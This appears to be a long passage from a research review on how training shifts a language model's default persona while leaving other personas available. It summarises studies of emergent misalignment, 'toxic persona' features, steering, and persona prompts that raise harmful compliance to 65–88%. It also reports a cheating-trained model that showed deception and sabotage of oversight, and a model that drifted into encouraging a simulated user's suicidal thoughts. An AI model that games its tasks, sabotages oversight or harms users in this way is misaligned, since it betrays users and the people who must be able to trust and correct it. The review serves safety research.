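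If fine-tuning only raised the prior weight of one reckless persona, the log odds of unsafe advice should rise by the same amount in every subject, and the line should have a slope of about 1. (This prediction is inferred from the mixture model, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not set out to test.) For flattery, the slope was close to 1 in experiments that updated only three layers of the network. For unsafe advice, it was mostly lower. After fine-tuning on extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four of the models and 0.16 in the fifth. So the models seem to have learned something specific to sports, besides becoming more reckless in general. The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which layers the researchers updated, which a single change in prior weight would not explain.

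### Are personas separate parts?

In the worked example, training can lower the cruel persona's weight without changing anything else, because the example defines the personas as separate, but real personas may overlap. *Many Are My Names* (2026) looks for features, recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, that produce the Assistant's characteristic traits. On average, these features were active in about 82% of samples when the model spoke as the Assistant and about 57% when it played someone else. Every role the model played used at least some of them nearly all the time. If the novelist's father relies on these features as much as those roles did, training the Assistant to be gentler might make the father gentler too.

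Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a shared default persona influences behaviour under every other persona. They start from an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small chat model. By default it accepted none of a set of harmful requests, but it accepted 76.1% under a system prompt that told it to accept. After they fine-tuned it to accept everything, it still accepted 26.2% under a system prompt that told it to refuse. The default evidently affects prompted behaviour. However, the odds formula would predict this even if the personas were fully separate, because the prior odds always multiply the evidence.

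In later experiments, they trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as flattery or working the word "goblin" into answers, under one of 15 system prompts. A behaviour usually spread further to other prompts if the training prompt had put the network in a state close to its default one. In another experiment, they first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it flattery under that prompt, the flattery spread much more widely. The gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under other prompts was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. This would be unexpected if personas were fully separate, and it suggests that a developer who trains the default may also change what the model does when it plays other parts.

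It may not be possible to count the personas. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as a position along a continuous direction in the network's activity, and found that some natural conversations make a model drift away from it. The mixture formula can handle a continuum by replacing the sum with an integral, as *PICLe* and *R²A* do. But the prior weight of "the cruel persona" then depends on which part of the continuum someone chooses to count as cruel.

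The two-persona model also doesn't represent the Assistant as the author of the scene the novelist requested. Her request gives overwhelming evidence about the father but very little about the Assistant. A fuller model would need one set of weights for the Assistant's character and another for the characters it writes.

### Does the network use Bayes' rule?

Even a perfect fit would not show that a network stores prior weights and multiplies them by likelihood ratios. *R²A* distinguishes selection from realization by function and does not require them to be separate modules. Arora and colleagues likewise say that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. On seven instruction-trained models, their formula had an average error of 0.163, while a plain logistic curve with no Bayesian justification had 0.160, and most of the differences between the formulas they compared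 were not significant.

Some evidence does look like updating. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures how improbable a model finds text written in the voice of another character. Under an ordinary prompt, the opening words are much more surprising to the model than they are under a prompt that names the character, and over the next several dozen tokens most of the gap closes. A Bayesian reader that began by expecting the Assistant would show the same pattern, but so would almost any predictor that makes use of what it has already read. The measure is also a running average, in which a surprising start would fade only gradually even if the model had recognised the character after a single sentence. (A lower prior weight for a persona should make its opening words more surprising too, which matters for measures that use surprise to detect forgetting.)

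Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter requirement. When the order of the data doesn't matter, as with repeated flips of the same coin, a Bayesian learner that extends the data with its own guesses should not change its predictions on average, because the guesses contain no new information. In three experiments they found violations of this rule, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The odds formula may still be a useful approximation, but the fitted prior weight of a persona then summarises the model's behaviour and may not correspond to any quantity inside the network.

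## Evidence that the capacity survives when the default changes

Under the mixture formula, training can make a trait rare by default while leaving it easy to request. Experiments can test whether real networks work this way. Some researchers compare a model's default behaviour with its behaviour under another persona. Others look inside the network for the mechanism that produced a behaviour the model no longer shows.

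### Learning from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned chat models on short stories about people, then looked for traces of those people in ordinary chats. The main experiment used 8,000 stories and the model Kimi-K2.6. Half of the stories had a helpful, polite adviser, and the other half had a contrasting character, such as a dismissive adviser who never really answers. When told not to do something, the helpful adviser started talking about bees and the dismissive adviser about crows. Half the stories of each kind included neither the instruction nor the talk about animals. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

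Chat models don't normally bring up crows when a user tells them to leave something alone, so a model that does must have learned the habit from the stories. In the test, a second language model played a user who chatted for two turns about an everyday matter, such as planning a barbecue, and then told the trained model not to do something. The trained model showed the helpful adviser's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. The gap was smallest, about 30% against 20%, when the contrasting character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. In all five pairs tested, the Assistant picked up more from the character it resembled.

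They then gave the same models a system prompt describing someone like the contrasting character. One described an assistant who resents being asked anything and wants the conversation to end. Under the dismissive and sarcastic prompts, the models instead favoured the animal of the matching character. The weights were the same in both tests, so the models had learned this habit too, although it rarely appeared by default. The results were weaker for prompts describing a saboteur, who gives subtly harmful advice in a confident tone, and a peer, who works through problems alongside the user. Those prompts mainly suppressed the helpful adviser's habit.

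Another experiment changed the persona gradually. This time the contrasting adviser was also helpful, but he was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers wrote system prompts that asked for one, two or all three of these features. When a prompt asked for two, the models already produced this adviser's animal more often than the other adviser's, and when it asked for all three, they almost never produced the other adviser's. Adding the features in a different order made little difference. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts if each feature counts as further evidence about who is speaking.

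The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a base model that has no Assistant by default. After training it on the stories, the researchers used example dialogues to introduce either a helpful assistant or "Fred", an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant adopted the helpful adviser's habit more than the other character's in all five pairs. Fred adopted the dismissive and sarcastic characters' habits more than the helpful adviser's, but he still adopted the adviser's habit more than that of the peer or the person asking for help.

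These results show that a model can be capable of a behaviour that its default persona seldom displays, and that a suitable persona can bring it out. However, the model learned both new habits at the same time. Talking about crows had never been the Assistant's default, and nobody had trained the model out of it, so the results might be different for a trait that the Assistant once had and then lost. The results also may not extend fully to ordinary training, because the effect in the base model became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

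Training on stories can also change what the Assistant does unasked. In another of the experiments, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which an adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model never gave harmful advice to users who stayed polite, but it did in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.3% without this training. The rude users had not asked for bad advice, so these responses count toward the model's default rate of harmful advice, and a tester who sampled only polite users would have missed them.

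In a separate experiment, characters in the training stories gave competent advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. After training, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, down from 36%. When the body language suggested enjoyment instead, the rate rose from 36% to 66%. The characters' dialogue was equally helpful in both sets of stories, so the training changed an inclination without showing the model any examples of worse work. However, the test was a forced choice between two tasks, so it recorded only a stated preference.

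*Story Imprinting* presents these findings as complicating the persona selection model. The stories were about human characters and gave no direct evidence about what kind of persona the Assistant is. A habit of mentioning crows is also unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining. The paper proposes instead that the network learns to follow one kind of internal state with one kind of behaviour, and repeats that behaviour whenever a later conversation puts it in a similar state. This explanation doesn't require a fixed set of personas, but it still allows a model to keep a behaviour that its usual state doesn't trigger.

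### What preference training left in GPT-2

If training leaves the capacity for a trait in place, some sign of it should remain in the weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for such signs in GPT2-medium, a small, early language model, before and after training it to be less toxic. They measured toxicity with an automated tool that scores text for abusive language.

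Each layer of the network contains a block that adds to the activations $x$ a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each $v_i$ makes certain words more likely when the block adds it. The matching $k_i$ controls when that happens, because the function $g$ is close to zero unless $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the network's activations, then searched for vectors $v_i$ that pointed the same way as the classifier. They found several that promoted swear words or insults such as "idiots" and "losers". On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

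They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same sentence. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers together shifted $x$, so that it tended not to point in the directions that activate the toxic vectors.

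To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the partners $k_i$ of seven toxic vectors by ten, which makes those vectors easier to switch on. The score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had just before the change.

The similarity of the weights is weak evidence by itself, because the same tiny changes halved the toxicity and might also have broken something. The return of the toxic text is better evidence that what produced it had survived. But Lee and colleagues brought it back by editing the weights, and a model has the capacity to portray a trait only if a prompt can bring it out. Toxicity in this experiment was also largely a matter of vocabulary, so a model could recover its swear words and still be unable to write a father who waits for the guests to listen.

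In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a network could do before fine-tuning. In one case, they built a network that counted how often a particular letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. When the two counts in the fine-tuning examples always differed by the same amount, the network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. They call a small addition like this a *wrapper*. They report that removing a few weights or neurons often returned a network to its old task, and that a little retraining on the original data did the same. They found similar results in a language model trained on simple stories.

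Jain and colleagues define a capability more broadly than the capacity to portray a trait. For them, a network has a capability if a simple linear calculation can read the right answer off the activations at some layer, even if the network's own output is wrong. A trait could therefore survive by this definition even if no prompt would bring it out.

The two studies also differ on where the change happens. Jain and colleagues found wrappers in small parts of the network, often in its later half, while Lee and colleagues found slight changes everywhere. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because preference training usually penalises a model for moving far from its original version, and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

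Later work on larger models supports the main idea that fine-tuning often uses what pretraining has already built, but it does not support treating every change as a thin wrapper around an otherwise unchanged model. In GPT-4o and several open models, changing the default makes some character-related features in the middle of the network more active and others less active. Heavier training can also damage the capacity itself, as in persona-model collapse.

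### Features for villains and helpers

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text. They then compared feature activity in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and found ten that had an especially strong influence on misalignment.

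The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active when users told a chat model to take on a persona that would ignore its rules. Raising the feature's activation in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

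Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment much as the persona selection model does, saying that training on bad advice strengthens the character most likely to give it. They also produced the effect by training the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives a model only a score for each answer and doesn't show it any text by a villain, so the model must already have been able to behave that way. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

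Wang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on harmless data would restore the original default. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. A little over a hundred examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

The capacity for good behaviour had survived here. About a hundred pieces of health advice could hardly teach a model from scratch to respond decently to questions about money or power, so it must have kept most of that ability while its default was different. However, the recovery was incomplete. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and on a broader set of tests some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their earlier levels after 180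 steps of training. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

In the follow-up *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (OpenAI, December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many related to answering questions and giving advice. The feature whose activity fell most was strongly active on the marker that opens each of the Assistant's turns, and on web pages written in the tone of a practical guide. Increasing its activity in the misaligned models brought their misalignment below 1%, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

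Lowering the features for helpful personas in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned, so misalignment seems to require more than the loss of a helpful persona. OpenAI compares the features for misaligned personas to drivers of misalignment and those for helpful personas to protection against it. It also speculates that a model trained to adopt any new persona must suppress its default one. That would fit the mixture formula, in which one persona can gain weight only if others lose it, but so far the evidence comes from one family of misaligned models.

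Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. For each model, they compared a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. The researchers selected about 30 features per model from those that had changed most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment.

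The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect with human writing by fine-tuning models on cleaned-up web documents that had strongly activated three of the features. These models often became incoherent, but they did not become misaligned while remaining coherent. The researchers also had a language model turn the same documents into questions and answers. Models fine-tuned on these gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time and few incoherent ones. Questions and answers based on random documents had a smaller effect.

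Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the Assistant's role, without having to create a new one. A model may be trained on text about any number of villains without the Assistant answering as they would. The results fit this interpretation well, but the experiment doesn't separate the question-and-answer format from the style of machine-written text, so either could explain the results.

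### What steering can establish

Vetter and colleagues steered an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B by raising a single feature, and 62% of its answers to eight open questions were misaligned, the highest rate in their study. Without steering, the aligned versions of this model had given no misaligned answers to those questions. In some of the steered answers, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and described cruel plans, though it sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical.

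This was the best result from one feature in one model, at the steering strength that worked best while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. The best feature in Gemma 2 9B reached 35%, and those in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reached about 25% and 16%. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, but the choice of feature mattered. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same list of most-changed features. The best rates for these random features averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features.

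So the network was able to produce misaligned answers when steered. The 62% is not an estimate of how often Gemma 3 gives such answers to its users, because the researchers added the feature to the activations at every token, which users cannot do. Estimating a default rate from the steering result would require knowing how often ordinary conversations make the feature equally active. Steering may also put a network into states that no text would produce. A cap on incoherent answers removes the most obvious failures of this kind, but a fluent answer could still come from such a state.

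If a model misbehaves unasked and stops when a researcher turns a feature down, that feature was probably contributing to the model's default behaviour. In misaligned versions of Gemma 2, lowering one feature reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in all three subjects. But in both Gemma 2 and Qwen, lowering the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it. A feature that can produce a trait is therefore not always the reason a particular model shows it.

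Correcting a behaviour doesn't always reveal its cause. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a Llama feature related to claims about the assistant's role, misaligned answers from the version trained on medical advice fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. But restoring a protective feature can stop a behaviour that has a different cause.

Researchers can also get some evidence of what a model is inclined to do when left alone by measuring a feature's activity without changing it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model scored zero for misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main test too, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The feature's activity was a hint of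 a problem that the main test had missed, but the other tests were needed to show what the model actually did.

### The Assistant's position among other personas

While the work on features concerns particular traits, Lu and colleagues studied the default persona as a whole. They measured where the default Assistant falls among 275 roles that they had prompted three open models to play. On a scale where the two most extreme roles along each direction of difference are at 0 and 1, the Assistant was only 0.03 from one end along the main direction, but at least 0.27 from either end along the next nine.

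Lu and colleagues define the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between a network's average activity when it answers as itself and when it plays other roles. Moving a model along this axis changes how completely it takes on a role. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

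The helpful end of the axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues used the axis from chat models to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the base models write more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals. Post-training may have added further associations to these helpful people, such as being an AI.

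The same study contains a comparison that comes close to a default rate and a cued rate. Lu and colleagues took harmful questions from 44 categories and asked them with and without a system prompt that assigned a persona likely to comply. Without the persona, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. With it, they did so between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Post-training had made harmful answers rare in these models, but it had left them well able to give such answers under another persona. (The questions themselves ask for something harmful, so the lower figures are not default rates in the strict sense.)

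Steering towards the Assistant reduced the harmful answers, and so did a method Lu and colleagues call activation capping, which raises activations to a threshold along the axis whenever they fall below it. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measures how convincingly a model can portray a villain, so capping might make a model less useful to a novelist without lowering its scores.

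A model can also move away from its default position when nobody asks it to. Lu and colleagues had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The user had not requested a cruel or reckless persona, so this is evidence about the model's disposition. Such drift is also why Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

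Requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved the models away from the Assistant, so writing the scene with the cruel father probably changed the network's internal state. That change need not last, because the content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell along the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. If so, a question about semicolons should bring the novelist's model most of the way back to the Assistant, even in the same conversation.

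Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models one of the 275 roles in a system prompt, asked an unrelated question, and then asked a harmful one. The further a model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The system prompt was still in the conversation, so this doesn't show that a model keeps playing a role after the request for it ends. Distance from the Assistant was only part of the explanation, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it and the demon gave more harmful answers.

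## When training also damages the capacity to portray a trait

Researchers who bring back a suppressed behaviour usually check whether it returns, but seldom how well the model performs it. After further training, a model may still write a cruel father, but a flatter one than before. Several groups have scored how well models play characters and found losses, though it is often unclear whether training caused them.

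### Persona-model collapse

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that fine-tuning on harmful examples can change a model in two ways. One is *reweighting*, in which the Assistant moves towards a darker character while the model's set of characters stays intact. The other is *persona-model collapse*. The "persona model" is whatever inside the network represents different characters, tells them apart and keeps each one consistent. In a collapse it deteriorates, so every character the model plays becomes cruder and less stable. Reweighting corresponds to the lower prior weight in the worked example, and collapse corresponds to the damaged persona. The same fine-tuning could cause both.

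They tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, and another on matching examples of secure code. The original models and the copies then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. One item was whether all children need to learn respect for authority. Each persona rated each item from 0 to 5 ten times, giving 30,000 ratings per model.

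After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratings moved from the middle of the scale to its ends. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers, and the insecure copy did so in 73%. The copy trained on secure code did so in 48%, so more than half of the rise also occurred with harmless data. In all four families, though, the insecure copy's ratings differed from the original's by 3.0 to 5.2 times as much as the secure copy's did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

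The personas also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}},$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the ten ratings that a persona gives to the same item, averaged over all personas and items. Robustness fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Because $R$ is a reciprocal, these figures are closer together than the underlying changes: a fall of 75% means that the spread of the ratings is four times as large, and a fall of 60% means that it is two and a half times as large.

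The two kinds of fine-tuning also produced different kinds of inconsistency. When a persona's ratings varied after secure code, they usually differed by a single point, as if the persona's opinion were stable. After insecure code, they more often differed by two points or more. In the insecure copy of GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 persona-item combinations had ratings at least four points apart, so the tour guide might reject a statement once and endorse it the next time. The secure copy had 2 such combinations, and the original model had none.

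There was no clear evidence that the fine-tuning had made the models worse at everything, which would be an obvious explanation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, no model family showed a detectable loss after fine-tuning on insecure code. However, the sample was only 228 questions, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 each scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, which is within the margin of error. GPT-4o was also tested on looking up numbers in a shuffled table, using the same answer format as the questionnaire. All three versions got 300 out of 300, so the version trained on insecure code could still follow the answering instructions.

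### How much of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind

The secure copies are the main reason for caution. Training on safe programming accounted for much of the lost robustness, even though it has no obvious connection to how steady a tour guide's moral opinions are. Narrow fine-tuning seems to disturb a model's characters even when the examples are harmless, and the harmful examples disturb them further.

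How much harmful training data adds to the damage depends on the questionnaire and the dataset. When GPT-4o answered a personality questionnaire instead of the moral one, the share of extreme ratings rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after training on insecure code and fell slightly, to 27.1%, after training on secure code. Robustness fell in both cases, by 77% with insecure code and 57% with secure code. Two Qwen models lost 38% to 47% of their robustness after training on other harmful datasets, which covered medicine, finance and extreme sports, compared with 26% after training on good medical advice. The differences between the personas' average ratings also grew with the harmful datasets, but several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error.

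The Qwen models in the main experiment also show signs of general damage. On eight open questions without any role-play, a judge rated the coherence of Qwen3's answers at 98.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code and 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code. A model that often fails to answer coherently as itself will presumably also struggle to answer as a tour guide. GPT-4o is the more convincing case because its insecure copy still scored 95.8. Costa and Vicente left a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, out of the main analysis because both copies answered most of the open questions with code.

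They also looked for the collapse inside Qwen3-235B. They gave the model 1,000 persona descriptions, recorded its activations at the end of each one, and calculated how many directions the differences between personas were spread over. Their measure is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If ten directions carry equal variance, the ratio is 10, and if one direction carries nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. Moving every persona the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged, so a lower value indicates more than a uniform shift. At the last layer, the insecure copy's ratio was 10.5% below the original's, and about 7 percentage points of that went beyond the change in the secure copy. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra loss was only about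 half a percentage point. With one training run for each copy, it is hard to know whether another run would show the same pattern.

If reweighting alone had turned the insecure copies into villains, they should answer the questionnaire as villains do. Costa and Vicente had the original versions of three of the models play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a vengeful prison guard. These characters gave low ratings to items about caring for others and fairness. The insecure copies, answering as themselves, rated those items and most of the others highly. This suggests that the copies had not become any of these eight characters, but they could still have become a deceitful character who wanted to pass as decent, since such a character would also claim to care about others.

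The ratings also have no right answers, since no one knows how strongly a Himalayan tour guide agrees that children should respect authority. The experiment can therefore detect a loss of gradation and consistency but not of accuracy. The models also weren't asked to write in character. Costa and Vicente suggest a more direct test, which is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original answers for each persona. If the Assistant still became malicious, reweighting would have happened without collapse.

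### Villains who only shout

The novelist is more likely to notice when a model plays a villain poorly than when it plays a tour guide inconsistently. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well that year's leading chat models played fictional characters. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters in four equal groups: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene to continue.

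A second language model then judged fidelity, meaning how well the character's words, actions and thoughts fitted the profile. It deducted between 1 and 5 points for each inconsistency. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the total of the deductions, $D_m$ is the largest single one and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term makes up for the greater opportunity for mistakes in a longer scene.

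Average fidelity was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models had trouble portraying selfishness even without malice. Rewording the prompt made little difference, and letting the models reason before answering made their portrayals of villains slightly worse.

In one scene, two ancient, scheming rulers meet outside a tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults until one flew into a rage and threatened to send the other back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and hints. Claude did not refuse the parts, but a character who loses her temper at once is not a convincing manipulator. Yi and colleagues found that replacing cunning with plain aggression was a common failure.

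Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, because the models lost most points on traits that such training discourages. The average penalty was higher for negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16), but the results for single traits fit this explanation less well. Villains described as cruel had an average penalty of 3.33, while paragons described as loyal had 3.43, and no developer trains a model against loyalty. Yi and colleagues also didn't test any model before its safety training, so their experiment establishes that the models played villains worse than heroes but doesn't establish the cause.

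### Other reasons for a bad villain

A model might portray a villain poorly because it refuses the part, which would hardly count as a loss of ability. The expert-actor prompt was meant to prevent such refusals, and the shouting rulers suggest that it mostly did. But a model can also accept the part and soften the character without saying so.

Such softening would be a kind of unwillingness, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured more directly in *RoleCDE*. They wrote nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with conventional moral ones, and had 17 models choose between two options and explain their choice. Choosing an option takes very little acting skill, yet 12 of the models sided with the role less than half the time. Across all 17, the rates ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning two small models on dilemmas of this kind made them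 side with the role more often, but barely changed their scores on a general role-playing test. If they had been unable to play the roles before, their general scores would probably have risen too.

However, many of the roles were ordinary people, such as a trade compliance officer who has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Lai and colleagues used a language model to derive values for each role that opposed the ethical choice, but an officer who reports the problem may still be in character.

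Villains may also be harder to write, because a schemer, unlike a paragon, has to say one thing, want another and keep track of who knows what. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a character's morality from its other features. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral, with similar lengths and numbers of facts. All five models they tested played the immoral characters worse. They then rewrote profiles to give the same characters the opposite morals. Turning good characters bad lowered the scores by as much as 22 points in scenes with several characters, but turning bad characters good raised them by at most 3.5. Morality evidently matters, but if it were the whole explanation, the two changes should be about equal. A rewritten profile may be less coherent than an original one, which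 would exaggerate the drop and hide some of the gain.

A judge model trained to prefer kindness might also give a convincing villain a low score because he is unkind. Jun and colleagues have some evidence against this. Without training the models further, they changed how they sampled tokens from two of them to give the immoral parts of a profile more influence. A judge that rewarded niceness should have lowered the scores for immoral characters, but their fidelity rose, from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. Human raters found the same overall pattern.

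This result also suggests that the ability was not entirely lost. The weights were the same before and after, so they must still have contained much of what the faithful portrayals needed, just as GPT-2 still contained the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues switched back on. But a plain instruction to stay in character had little effect on the immoral characters, so it remains unclear whether any prompt could produce those portrayals. The recovery was also incomplete. In Qwen3-8B, the immoral characters now matched their profiles as well as the moral ones did, but the gap in how lifelike they seemed was as large as before.

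### Comparing models before and after alignment training

The ideal test of how alignment training affects a model's portrayal of villains would compare the same model immediately before and after that training. Jun and colleagues come closest, comparing OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after the preference training that followed.

| OLMo-3.1-32B | Before preference training | After |
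|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, moral characters | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Fidelity, immoral characters | 13.44 | 7.01 |
| Average of three scores, moral characters | 19.70 | 25.42 |
| Average of three scores, immoral characters | 15.37 | 17.79 |

Preference training nearly halved fidelity for immoral characters and slightly raised it for moral ones. Before this training, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. This change is the best evidence that alignment training makes models worse at portraying villains. The difficulty of the characters and the taste of the judge cannot easily explain it, since both were the same before and after training. Yet the average of the scores for fidelity, how lifelike the characters are and how good the story is rose even for immoral characters, because the villains were better written even though they matched their profiles less closely.

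It is still only one model, and the earlier stage was not a base model, because it had already been trained on curated conversations. Two other papers compare base models with post-trained ones, but at imitating ordinary people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tests how well they reproduce people's opinions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) includes a single pair of small Qwen models, in which the base version imitated real users' messages somewhat more closely. Comparisons with a base model also measure all of post-training at once, including the parts that teach a model to hold a conversation. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the similar phrase "persona collapse" for a lack of variety across a simulated population, but the models it follows through further training had all been post-trained already. So far, no experiment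 has isolated the effect of alignment training on how well a model can play a villain.

### The default inside the role

A model may have an accurate picture of the character it is playing and still act too much like itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ANIMASK* with 20 short stories and 20 drama scripts. They stopped each one a little past the middle and had each of six recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the main characters from there. They collected 3,846 decisions that affected the story.

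At each decision, Zhang and colleagues ran the model again without the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. A judge sorted every action into one of five levels of force: yield, hold back, press, oppose openly, or cross a line by means such as threats, theft or deception. The judge also read the character's profile, without seeing what the character had done, and decided which level the persona called for. The researchers could then compare what the persona called for, what the character did and what the model did by default.

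About three times in four, the default action already fit the persona, so a character can look faithful even when the persona has changed nothing. The default was weaker than the persona called for on about one choice in six, and stronger on about one in ten. But with the persona in place, the character usually moved some way towards what the profile called for, and the default overrode the persona in only 6% to 11% of decisions, depending on the model. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time.

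One character's profile put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In interviews during the story, she affirmed this every time and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits. At a decision that called for force, the model backed down both with her persona and without it. Across characters, interview scores had almost no relation to how often the persona changed the character's decisions (correlations between −0.22 and +0.09).

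Average interview scores stayed between 87 and 96, high enough to reassure anyone checking only whether the persona was present. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) likewise finds that a simple classifier could often identify which persona had written a post. For texts by the model Gemma, it was right 50.8% of the time, 22 times the rate expected from guessing. But a persona's voice can be easy to recognise even if the persona never does anything the model wouldn't have done anyway.

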